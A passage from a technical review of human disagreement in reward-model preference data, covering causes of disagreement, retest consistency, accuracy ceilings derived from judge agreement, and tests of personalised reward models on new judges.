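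The researchers counted a pair as divided if judges preferred different replies, leaving out pairs on which every judge had only a slight preference or called a tie. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one judge who strongly preferred it. The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset to list the causes of disagreement. Three of them then labelled 50 more from each to check that they applied the list in the same way, and their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

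| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

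The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. Length was the most common cause in both datasets. When one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, the judges were split between a 356-word reply and a 53-word one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request, and that most come from individual preferences rather than annotation error.

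The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is stronger than for the second. The researchers showed that most divided pairs contain something reasonable people could disagree about, but not that the judges would have given the same answers again. The necklace pair would also divide judges who had no view on length and picked on a whim. The list of causes has no category for a careless or undecided judge, and its "errors" are mistakes in the replies, which judges may miss or weigh differently. So the 14% and 24% aren't estimates of within-judge noise.

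Later work is relevant to parts of the conclusion but doesn't settle it. *Whose Gold?* (2026) returned to MultiPref and found that only 27.6% of pairs had agreement both between the two crowdworkers and between the two experts. This confirms that disagreement is widespread but doesn't explain it. The paper also tried PRISM, but each conversation in that dataset has only one participant, so no two people rate the same item.

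Unlike Zhang and colleagues, *ToxiREX* (2026) asked the annotators themselves about their disagreements. They had labelled toxic comments, giving identical answers on 34% to 82% of them, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked cases in which different answers were equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreements to different but valid readings. This supports the view that careful people can reasonably differ, but it also suggests that many recorded disagreements disappear once annotators can discuss them. Labelling toxicity is a different task from choosing a reply, so the proportions may not carry over.

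*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two replies before choosing one. Those who went back and forth at least twice were more likely to disagree with other judges, which the study interprets as indecision. An undecided judge may well choose differently next time. But someone with firm tastes could also hesitate, for instance if one reply is more accurate and the other is easier to read.

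### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether reward models are less decisive when judges disagree. They trained models from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One type of model learned to predict the judges' 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2. When trained on combined labels, it scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart on pairs with high agreement and 1.22 points apart on divided pairs. The average gap was 1.34 on pairs with strong preferences in both directions, so the model was more decisive where the conflict was sharper. On pairs that most judges called a tie, the average gap was 0.86.

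Larger models had similar trouble with ties. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading reward model at the time, gave its favoured reply an average probability of 0.84 on MultiPref pairs with high agreement. On pairs that most judges called a tie, the average was still 0.76, when it should have been about 0.5.

Training on every judge's answer instead of the combined label made models less confident on all kinds of pairs, including those where judges agreed. For a Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref, the average probability fell from 0.79 to 0.67 where judges agreed and from 0.66 to 0.58 where they called a tie. Zhang and colleagues had more success with models that predict a range of scores for each reply, which raised the AUROC for spotting divided pairs by 0.16 over standard reward models. (AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random divided pair as more divided than a random agreed one.)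 All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current ones. Even a model that spots every divided pair could not show whether the judges had different tastes or were guessing, because its training data contained no repeat judgments by the same judge.

### Asking the same judges again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, includes a small retest. Participants compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

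With 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 78%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", and doing so on the repeat counted as failing to pick the same side, so the other 32% were not all reversals. Across the study, 18% of answers were ties. A person who answered at random with that tie rate would pick the same side only 41% of the time, so even the slight preferences were probably not pure guesses.

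The retest can't be used to estimate τ because no two people judged the same pairs, as each person judged replies to their own questions. It does suggest that within-judge noise is substantial, even over three days and on questions that matter to the judge. Inconsistency of this size would keep any model's accuracy well below 100%.

Retests of other judgments can show much more consistency. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two replies were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the replies in reverse order. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals. Yet different people agreed only weakly about overall similarity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373 (another measure of agreement corrected for chance). Stable differences between judges would produce this combination. However,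 a one-point change is enough to turn a slight preference for A into a tie, so judges whose preference ratings were equally steady could still change many of their picks.

### Answers without a prior preference

The repeat test assumes that each judge has some underlying tendency to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is often false. They draw on survey research going back to Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, which found that many people answered the same political question almost at random from one interview to the next. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and people give them out of politeness or to avoid seeming ignorant. Psychologists have also found that people construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For instance, they choose differently when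 a doctor cites a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that researchers should check whether answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. There is nothing to learn from a non-attitude, and what can be learned from a constructed preference depends on the wording and the occasion. If a judge has neither a stable view nor a stable way of weighing the options, a judge-specific model would learn only what happened to influence the answers in one session.

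Researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, where people rate replies on a 100-point scale. In 136 of 683 cases (19.9%), the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to very similar exchanges. In 44 of these, the request, the reply and the model were identical. One person rated the same polite response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a reply that declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures, such as not reading the reply, and one as a real but unsettled view.

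PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. It included three pairs of requests that had the same meaning in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

These cases show that some answers are unstable, but not how common non-attitudes are. As the researchers acknowledge, they selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of those cases, not of all answers. They also decided for themselves whether a stable preference about each exchange was plausible. They considered stable preferences about greetings implausible, which largely explains why every inconsistent rating of a greeting was classified as a non-attitude. Most ratings were fairly stable. Scores for the similar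 exchanges in PRISM differed by 15 or more points 19.9% of the time, compared with about 72% for two scores drawn uniformly at random from a 100-point scale.

Ratings may also be less stable than choices. A person in a bad mood might lower every score by 30 points and still prefer the same reply in each pair. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete replies can be more direct than answering an abstract question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. Their argument is strongest for contested subjects, such as political neutrality or emotional support.

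A further objection is that a preference can be worth predicting even if it isn't fixed in advance. If someone picks A on 75% of occasions, a model can learn that tendency (m = 0.5 in the notation above). Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but reply that an average can still mix real considerations with the effects of wording or order, and a model should not learn those effects. Randomising the order and varying the wording would help to separate the two. The repeat test with a tie option could then show how many judges have any tendency left.

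Discarding inconsistent judges is a riskier remedy. In PluriHarms, removing them reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the judges rated harm 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues treat as evidence that inconsistency biases the results. But the scale itself may explain part of this difference, because a judge who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency would then favour severe judges over lenient ones and remove a real difference in taste along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

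## How accurate could a perfect predictor be?

On news summaries, the larger reward model from Stiennon and colleagues agreed with judges almost as often as the judges agreed with one another (66.5% against 66.9%). The model may still have had room to improve, because a perfect predictor could agree with judges more often than another judge does. Each judge has individual tastes and makes mistakes. If 70% of people prefer reply A, a person chosen at random prefers B 30% of the time, and will then disagree with most other people. A model that always picks A will agree with 70% of people.

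### Three quantities for one pair

Suppose a share p of judges pick reply A. Two judges chosen at random agree if both pick A or both pick B, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

A pooled model does best by picking the more popular reply, so its ceiling is

max(p, 1 − p).

A judge-specific model can make a different pick for each judge. If a judge picks A from this pair with probability q, the best prediction for that judge is the likelier answer, which is right with probability max(q, 1 − q). The model's accuracy ceiling on the pair is the average of max(q, 1 − q) over all judges. Within-judge noise lowers this ceiling, but differences in taste between judges don't.

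On a test with many pairs, each quantity becomes an average over the pairs. For a single pair with a 70–30 split, the scores are:

| What makes the prediction | What it has to match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another random judge | One random judge | 58% |
| The popular answer | One random judge | 70% |
| The popular answer | The majority of three judges | 78.4% |
| Each judge's own likelier answer | That judge | 70% to 100% |

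The last row is a range because p alone doesn't determine the best possible accuracy. If every judge picks A on 70% of occasions, even a perfect model of each judge is right only 70% of the time. Such a model would always be right if 70% of judges always picked A and the rest always picked B. Its accuracy can't fall below 70%, because predicting A for every judge is already right 70% of the time.

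The third row adds the probability that all three judges pick A (0.343) to the probability that exactly two do (0.441), which gives 0.784. Picking A would match the majority of five judges 83.7% of the time and the majority of nine 90.1% of the time, without the model having learned anything more. A ceiling therefore applies only to the target it was calculated for. For this reason, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) calculates separate limits for a random judge's answer, the majority's answer and the full distribution of answers.

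### Human agreement is a floor

Let d be the margin between the two sides on a pair, |2p − 1|, so a 70–30 split has d = 0.4. Agreement between two judges is then (1 + d²)/2, and the pooled ceiling is (1 + d)/2. Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so agreement can't exceed the pooled ceiling. The two are equal only on pairs where judges are unanimous or evenly split.

Agreement also limits how high the ceiling can be. If a is the average agreement over a set of pairs, the average of d² is 2a − 1. The average of d can't exceed the square root of the average of d², because their difference would otherwise give d a negative variance. Together, the two limits are

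a ≤ pooled ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

Both limits can be reached. Suppose two judges agree 58% of the time. If judges split 70–30 on every pair of replies, the pooled ceiling is 70%. If they are unanimous on 16% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling is 58%. The limits assume that each judge picks one of the two replies without knowing the others' picks, and that the judges in the test come from the same population.

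| Agreement between two judges | Lowest possible pooled ceiling | Highest possible pooled ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72.4% |
| 66.9% | 66.9% | 79.1% |
| 71.4% | 71.4% | 82.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 94.7% |

Stiennon and colleagues don't calculate a ceiling, but the second row applies the formula to their news summaries. Their model's 66.5% accuracy could have been close to the best a pooled model could do, or more than 12 points below it.

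Scores well above human agreement are easy to find. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), people rated 1,200 figures from computer science papers on a 10-point scale, with at least three ratings per figure. Two people's overall ratings were within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, while the best automated judge was within one point of a figure's average rating 93.4% of the time. However, giving every figure 8.13, the average for the whole set, would have achieved 87.9%, which is also about 16 points above human agreement. Deng and colleagues say that the human and automated rates measure different things, and they don't claim that the automated judge is better than a person.

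### Agreement figures from 2020

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement to check the quality of their data. In an earlier project, hired judges had preferred summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. For the 2020 study, the researchers trained the judges, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly compared the judges' picks with their own. On one set of summaries, hired judges agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error were 2 and 4 points, so the hired judges may not have agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

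Agreement between judges and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient judges and hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient judges and easiest ones. Researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. The same people can therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy, depending on whether they judge alone or after discussion.

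In the training data, two hired judges agreed 72% of the time. Where enough of them had judged the same comparison, taking the majority answer of three judges raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually collected one answer per comparison so they could cover more comparisons.

That gain of five points helps us estimate the pooled ceiling if hired judges and researchers have the same mix of preferences. If every comparison were either unanimous or evenly split, taking a majority wouldn't help, and the ceiling would be 72%. If every comparison had the same split, the majority of three would agree with researchers 78% of the time, and the ceiling would be 83%. The observed 77% is close to the second case, but an error of a few points in either measured figure would make this inference much weaker.

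### A "practical upper bound" of 71.4%

Researchers still use human agreement as a ceiling on a predictor's accuracy. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had sixteen experts, each with at least a master's degree, compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI agents. Three experts judged each pair, and two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time.

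The researchers then trained a model to write a scoring rubric for each request. A language model scores both reports against the rubric, and the higher-scoring report counts as the trained model's pick. On new pairs, this pick matched the experts' majority choice 65.68% of the time. Lv and colleagues call the 71.4% a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels. They conclude that their model has closed most of the gap, and that the remaining errors come mainly from ambiguous pairs rather than the model's limits.

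But 71.4% is the lowest possible value of the pooled ceiling. Putting 0.714 into the formula above gives a range of 71.4% to 82.7%, which the paper doesn't calculate. The experts' rate of unanimous verdicts, 57.8%, can't narrow this range. For a preference share of p, three judges are unanimous with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p), and two agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), so both rates give the same information about p. A fourth expert on each pair would help, because the frequency of two-against-two splits would show whether disagreement was concentrated on a few pairs or spread over many.

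The range also applies to the wrong target, one random expert, whereas Lv and colleagues scored their model against the majority of three. The ceiling for predicting the majority is still 71.4% at the lower end, where every pair is unanimous or evenly split, but rises to 92.1% at the upper end, where every pair has the same split. The model could therefore be 6 to 26 points below the ceiling, which puts it 37% to 73% of the way there from guessing (50%). The data don't show whether the remaining errors come from ambiguous reports or from a weak model.

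The ceiling also varies by topic. The experts' kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. Since κ = 2a − 1 for pairs in random order, the upper limit on the pooled ceiling is (1 + √κ)/2. The ceiling for predicting a random expert's answer is therefore about 75% to 85% for law and 67% to 79% for the arts, so a model could score lower on the arts without being any worse at them.

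### The ceiling for a judge-specific model

The same algebra works for one judge answering twice. If the judge picks A with probability q, the two answers match with probability q² + (1 − q)², and the best prediction is right with probability max(q, 1 − q). The average rate at which judges repeat their answers can therefore replace *a* in the formula.

In the worked example for the repeat test, judges split 70–30 on a pair, and a judge who answered again gave the same answer 80% of the time. The pooled ceiling for that pair is 70%, while the 80% repeat agreement puts the ceiling for a judge-specific model between 80% and about 89%. These are calculated values, not measurements of real judges.

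The two populations described with that example are at the ends of the range. If every judge had a favourite and picked it 89% of the time, a model that knew the favourites would be right 89% of the time. If 40% of judges had no preference and the rest always picked their favourite, the model would predict half of the first group's answers and all of the second's, or 80% overall. Personalisation could therefore add at most 10 to 19 points here, depending on the population.

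A real model would probably gain less, because it has to infer a judge's tastes from limited information. A model that has seen ten earlier answers has a lower ceiling than one that knows the judge completely. If judges remember their first answers, repeat agreement will also overstate the ceiling.

What counts as noise depends on what the model can observe. Suppose a judge with no view about a pair always picks the reply on the left. If the researcher reverses the order for the repeat, the judge's answer will change and look like noise, but a model that knows the order could predict both answers. The formula's limit applies only to models that don't use such information, so a model that does use it can exceed the limit.

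### Why a few judges make the ceiling look too high

The formula for the pooled ceiling uses the preference share in the whole population, which nobody observes. An obvious substitute is the share among the sampled judges. If two of three judges pick A, the estimated ceiling for that pair is 67%, and if all three do, it is 100%.

This estimate is too high, even when the judges are chosen fairly. Suppose three judges toss coins. They all give the same answer a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the average majority share is

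¼ × 100% + ¾ × 66.7% = 75%.

The estimate implies that a good model could be right 75% of the time, but no model can predict a coin toss more than 50% of the time. Chance makes some samples lopsided, and taking the larger share counts every lopsided sample as evidence of a real preference. More judges reduce the bias, but slowly:

| Coin-tossing judges per pair | Average majority share | True ceiling |
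|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 69% | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 50% |

On a pair that really splits 70–30, the majority share among three judges averages 79%, which is 9 points too high. The agreement rate doesn't have this bias. For example, if three judges decide by coin toss, all three pairs of judges agree when the vote is unanimous, and one pair agrees when it is split. The agreement rate therefore averages 50%, which is the true rate. This is a good reason to calculate the range from agreement rates instead of using majority shares directly.

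Inoshita uses GoEmotions, a dataset in which people labelled the emotions expressed in short texts, to show how much the bias can matter. Each text had 3.41 judges on average. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the observed shares implied that even a perfect pooled classifier would be wrong 25.8% of the time. A method designed for small samples gave 39.1%. An existing classifier was wrong 38.8% of the time, so a third of its errors could still be removed according to the first estimate, while it had already reached the limit according to the second.

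### Estimating on half of the judges and testing on the rest

In August 2026, Inoshita proposed using separate groups of judges to set the ceiling and to test the model. For each text, a random half of the judges provides the estimate of how opinion divides, and the classifier must predict the answers of the other half. If the number of judges is odd, the extra judge joins the estimating half. Without this separation, the same chance votes affect both the ceiling and the test, so a model can appear to have reached or passed the limit of human predictability.

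The method can also check the ceiling directly. For preference pairs, a researcher could take the majority choice in the estimating half and count how often judges in the testing half agree with it. If the judges choose at random, the majority in one half doesn't predict choices in the other, so agreement averages 50% regardless of the number of judges.

This check gives a result that is too low when judges do have preferences, because a small group often has the wrong majority. On a pair that splits 70–30, a single estimating judge matches a new judge 58% of the time, which is the agreement rate. The majority of three estimating judges matches a new judge 61% of the time, the majority of nine 66%, and the majority of twenty-five 69%, close to the true ceiling of 70%. The average majority share is too high and the split-judge score is too low, so the ceiling lies between them, apart from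 sampling error.

An estimate from three people is still imprecise after splitting the judges. Inoshita calculated what share of the GoEmotions classifier's errors was unavoidable, using several corrections for small samples, with and without a model of careless answers. The results ranged from 38% to 103%. A figure above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten a perfect predictor. Inoshita treats such a figure as a warning that the ceiling is wrong or that test answers have leaked into training, not as evidence of superhuman ability. The only claim that held under every variation was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

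These results are for emotion labels, where judges choose among several classes. With two options there are fewer shares to estimate, but the coin-tossing example shows that the bias is still large with three judges.

### Noise ceilings for correlations

Neuroscientists and psychologists have long estimated a similar limit, called a noise ceiling, for models that predict average ratings. They usually score these models by correlation, which is 1 when predictions and ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Even a perfect model of the population's average will correlate imperfectly with the average of a few people's ratings, because a small sample is noisy.

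Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, estimated a noise ceiling for a model that predicts how safe streets look in photographs. In 70 sessions, people in Huddersfield gave 3,669 ratings to 494 images. The researchers divided each image's ratings at random into two halves, averaged each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. Over 2,000 random divisions, the mean correlation was 0.356. Each half had only half of the ratings, so they used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full set:

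2 × 0.356 / (1 + 0.356) = 0.525.

The noise ceiling is the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.525, the ceiling is 0.725, although Parkinson and colleagues report 0.737. Their model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.262, a little over a third of the ceiling by either figure. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the model rather than noisy ratings.

The noise ceiling for average ratings rises as more people rate each image. Parkinson and colleagues estimate that it would be 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. Averaging many ratings removes both within-judge noise and differences of taste. But when judges split 70–30 on a pair, the pooled ceiling for predicting one random judge stays at 70% however many people vote, because the next judge will belong to the minority 30% of the time. A model can therefore be close to the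 noise ceiling for average ratings and still predict individuals poorly. Parkinson and colleagues also point out that their estimate applies only to the population that supplied the ratings.

Some noise ceilings are too low because they don't match the target. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested language models on 20 sets of human judgments. As an upper bound, they used the average correlation between one person's ratings and everyone's combined ratings. For machine-written recipes, the bound was 0.65, but GPT-4o reached 0.78. Bavaresco and colleagues explain that their bounds are estimates and that models may exceed them because of error.

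A group's average rating is roughly the best single prediction of its members' ratings, so its average correlation with individuals is a sensible limit for a model that has to predict individuals. Bavaresco and colleagues compared their models with the combined ratings instead. A model can match those better than a typical person does, because its predictions don't have to reflect that person's quirks. A model can therefore exceed their bound, though the bound is still useful for comparing a model with one human judge.

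### Corrections that assume one true answer

Another approach treats disagreement as error and tries to estimate the judges' accuracy. In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked 203 travel experts to compare itineraries. Three experts judged each of 1,468 pairs and could pick either itinerary or neither. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.69% of the time, almost the same rate as in the study of research reports.

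Qu and colleagues assume that each pair has one true answer, that every expert gives it with the same probability r, and that mistakes are split evenly between the other two options. Two experts then agree with probability r² + (1 − r)²/2. Setting this equal to 0.7169 gives r = 83.9%, which the researchers call the human reliability ceiling. Their scoring system agreed with the experts on 60.29% of pairs. Under the same assumptions, this implies 68.9% agreement with the assumed true answers, or 82.1% of the ceiling.

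With two options instead of three, the formula for r becomes (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, which is the upper limit on the pooled ceiling. The correction therefore assumes the most favourable case, in which every pair is equally easy. It also assumes the system was scored against single experts, but Qu and colleagues scored it against majority votes. Under their model, when a majority of three experts favoured one itinerary, that choice would be the true answer about 98% of the time. Correcting the score for errors in those labels would raise it only from 60.3% to about 61%.

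As a check, Qu and colleagues calculate how often all three experts should agree. They report 59.4%, although their formula gives 59.2%, and both are close to the observed 59.0%. But differences in taste could produce the same result, so the check can't show whether experts disagree because they make mistakes or because they want different holidays. If 83.9% of experts firmly preferred one itinerary in each pair, and the others divided evenly between the second itinerary and neither, all three would also agree 59.2% of the time.

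The assumption fails completely for the earlier example of eighty judges who always pick the shorter reply and twenty who always pick the longer one. Two judges picked at random agree 68% of the time, so the correction puts each judge's accuracy at 80%, even though nobody has made a mistake. It also raises the pooled model's accuracy from 80% to 100%, although that model is wrong about the twenty every time. A judge-specific model that predicts everyone correctly would get a corrected score of 133%.

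## What does it mean to generalise to new judges?

A model with weights for Ana and Ben has none for Carla, who hasn't judged any pairs. How useful it is to her depends on what it learned from the other two. If it learned that people differ over brevity, a few of her answers would show how much she values brevity, but those answers would be of little help if it learned only how Ana and Ben tend to choose.

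### Four tests

Researchers can check this by varying who supplies the test answers and how many of a judge's earlier answers the model receives.

| Test | What the model has to go on | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs, known judges | Many earlier answers from the same judges | The model can apply these people's tastes to new replies |
| New judges, no answers | Nothing except that they come from the same pool | The model has learned what people in the pool have in common |
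| New judges, a few answers | Perhaps 5 to 50 answers from each new judge | The shared features cover the ways in which people in the pool differ |
| Judges from another population | Nothing, or a few answers | The learned tastes or features are not peculiar to the original pool |

Barreto and colleagues use "intra-user generalisation" to mean success with known judges and "inter-user generalisation" to mean success across the whole population, including people who supplied no training data.

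A developer could do well on known judges by training a separate reward model for each. These models would share nothing, so they would be useless for Carla.

Even a judge-specific model has to make the same predictions for every new judge who has given no answers. Its accuracy on them therefore can't exceed the pooled ceiling, which is 80% in the example where eighty judges like short replies and twenty like long ones. A score near 80% would show that the model has learned the pool's most common preference, but not that it can represent the twenty judges who like long replies.

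A few answers from each new judge can raise the score. If brevity is one of the shared features, several of Carla's choices between long and short replies will show whether she gives it positive or negative weight, and accuracy can rise from 80% towards 100%. If no feature tracks length, no set of weights will help. The improvement over the pooled prediction for the same people therefore measures how well the features cover their differences.

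The average taste may differ in another population even if the features still apply. Suppose only 20% of judges in a second country like short replies. A pooled model from the first country would fall from 80% to 20% accuracy on pairs about length, but a model with a brevity feature could recover after a few answers from each judge. Accuracy before this adjustment tests the average taste, and accuracy after it tests the features, so it makes sense to report both.

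### The InstructGPT test

An early test on new judges comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a set of language models trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to compare replies. They split these judges into five groups, trained reward models on the preferences of four groups and tested them on the preferences of the fifth. They repeated this for each group in turn, using three random seeds.

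The reward models predicted 72.4% (±0.4 points) of the preferences of judges in their training groups and 69.6% (±0.9 points) of the preferences of judges in the group left out, so they kept seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing. The 2.8-point gap can't be due to one group being harder to predict, because every judge was in the training groups for some models and in the left-out group for others. This is good evidence that the models had learned mostly what the contractors had in common, rather than the habits of particular people.

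The contractors had a lot in common. Ouyang and colleagues recruited them through Upwork and Scale AI, and most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. A screening test selected people partly for how often they agreed with the researchers, so people with very different standards were less likely to be in any of the five groups. The contractors also received detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

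The researchers told judges to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A reward model that had learned to follow the written instructions could predict the preferences of any judge who followed them, without having learned much about what people want when nobody tells them what to look for.

For a second check, the researchers hired more people from the same companies without giving them the screening test. These judges preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of the older model GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. But this check compared language models and didn't measure a reward model's accuracy on pairs. The difference in quality was also large (the original contractors preferred the biggest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time), so people with quite different tastes could have reached the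 same verdict.

The unscreened judges agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original contractors. Screening may therefore not have made the contractors more alike, although the two groups may have judged different replies. At these rates, the formula for the pooled ceiling gives a range of 73% to 84% for the original contractors and 77% to 87% for the unscreened judges. A model could therefore score a few points higher on the unscreened group without having learned that group's preferences any better.

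The reward models were pooled, so the five-group test couldn't show whether they represented differences between judges. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect the preferences of a particular set of people, and call for more work on broader groups and on requests where people disagree.

### More judges or more answers from each?

Forty judges may be too few for a precise test, even if they answer thousands of pairs. Barreto and colleagues analyse this problem by splitting the variation in a model's loss into two parts. B, the variance between judges, measures how much the average loss differs from one judge to another. W, the average variance within a judge, measures how much the loss differs from pair to pair for the same judge.

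Suppose m judges each answer n pairs. Averaging a judge's n losses reduces the variation within that judge to W/n but leaves B unchanged. Averaging over m judges then divides both parts by m, so the variance of the overall average is

(B + W/n) / m.

Barreto and colleagues use this to limit how far the loss on the sampled judges can be from the loss in the whole population. For a fixed model whose loss lies between 0 and 1, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

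[g + √(g² + 18gm(B + W/n))] / (3m), where g = ln(2/δ).

With a fixed number of judges, adding pairs per judge reduces this limit only to a certain level, because B remains. Adding judges reduces it towards zero, even if each judge answers only one pair. For a fixed total number of answers, the limit is lowest with one answer per judge.

W includes more than the within-judge noise that a repeat test measures. A model's loss on one judge would vary even if that judge always gave the same answers, because some pairs are easier to predict than others.

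The effect on an accuracy score can be large. Suppose a model predicts 60% of answers correctly on average, and its accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across judges. If a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Of this, 0.1² = 0.01 is between judges and the remaining 0.23 is within judges. The standard errors below are the square root of (0.01 + 0.23/n)/m.

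| Judges | Pairs per judge | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 1.5 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.1 points |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.2 points |

Even an unlimited number of pairs from 20 judges would be less informative than one answer from each of 2,000 people. A researcher who treated the 2,000 answers from 20 judges as independent would report a standard error of 1.1 points, less than half the true figure. The calculation assumes each judge receives a fresh random set of pairs. If everyone judges the same few pairs, the random choice of pairs adds further error.

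The formal limit on the error is larger than the standard error. At 95% confidence, it is 15 points for 20 judges with 100 pairs each and 3 points for 2,000 judges with one pair each. It applies only to a model chosen before seeing the answers. For a model fitted to the answers, Barreto and colleagues prove a second limit that grows with the variety of models the training could have produced. A judge-specific model allows more variety than a pooled one, so it may need more data, and it has no advantage if all judges have the same taste.

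With one answer per judge, a researcher also cannot test whether a model can adapt to a new person. In simulations by Barreto and colleagues, 30 answers were enough to adapt a model well to a new judge. If a researcher uses 30 answers to adapt the model and 10 more to test it, 2,000 answers cover only 50 judges, and the standard error in the example above would be 2.6 points. Comparing two models on the same judges is usually more precise, because judges who are hard for one model to predict tend to be hard for the other.

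Tests on real people also require judges who have each given enough answers. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) introduced a benchmark with different people in its training, validation and test sets. It has 378 test users from PRISM and 89 from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. If accuracy varied between users with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 89 users would have a standard error of at least about 1.1 points, however many answers each user gave. The benchmark's filters kept only 131 of Chatbot Arena's 13,383 users, so a good score there may not apply to people who use the site only occasionally.

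### A pooled model trained on the same data

A judge-specific model often beats the reward model it started from, but much of the improvement may come from training on more relevant data, so a fair comparison needs a pooled model trained on the same answers. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *One Adapts to Any*. They trained on half of the users in PRISM and in a set of Reddit summaries, then adapted their model to the other half using some of each person's answers. The table shows accuracy on further answers from these new users, averaged over 20 random splits of the users.

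| Model | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Pooled model trained on the same data | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| Judge-specific model | 64.9% | 69.5% |

On PRISM, the judge-specific model was 5.4 points better than the original reward model, but only 0.7 points better than the pooled one. On the Reddit summaries, the gains were 6.9 and 1.3 points. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require any information about who was judging. Two earlier judge-specific methods, LoRe and PAL, did worse than the pooled model on PRISM, with accuracies of 63.1% and 61.4%.

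Cai and colleagues also found almost no difference between known and new users in PRISM, with the judge-specific model scoring 64.8% on known users and 64.9% on new ones. A gap this small could mean that the model's shared features apply equally well to everyone, but a model that learns nothing about individuals would show one too, because it has no advantage on people it has seen before. The pooled model's scores were just as close (64.3% and 64.2%). A small gap is therefore good evidence of judge-specific learning only if the model also beats the pooled one.

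### Keeping pairs out of training

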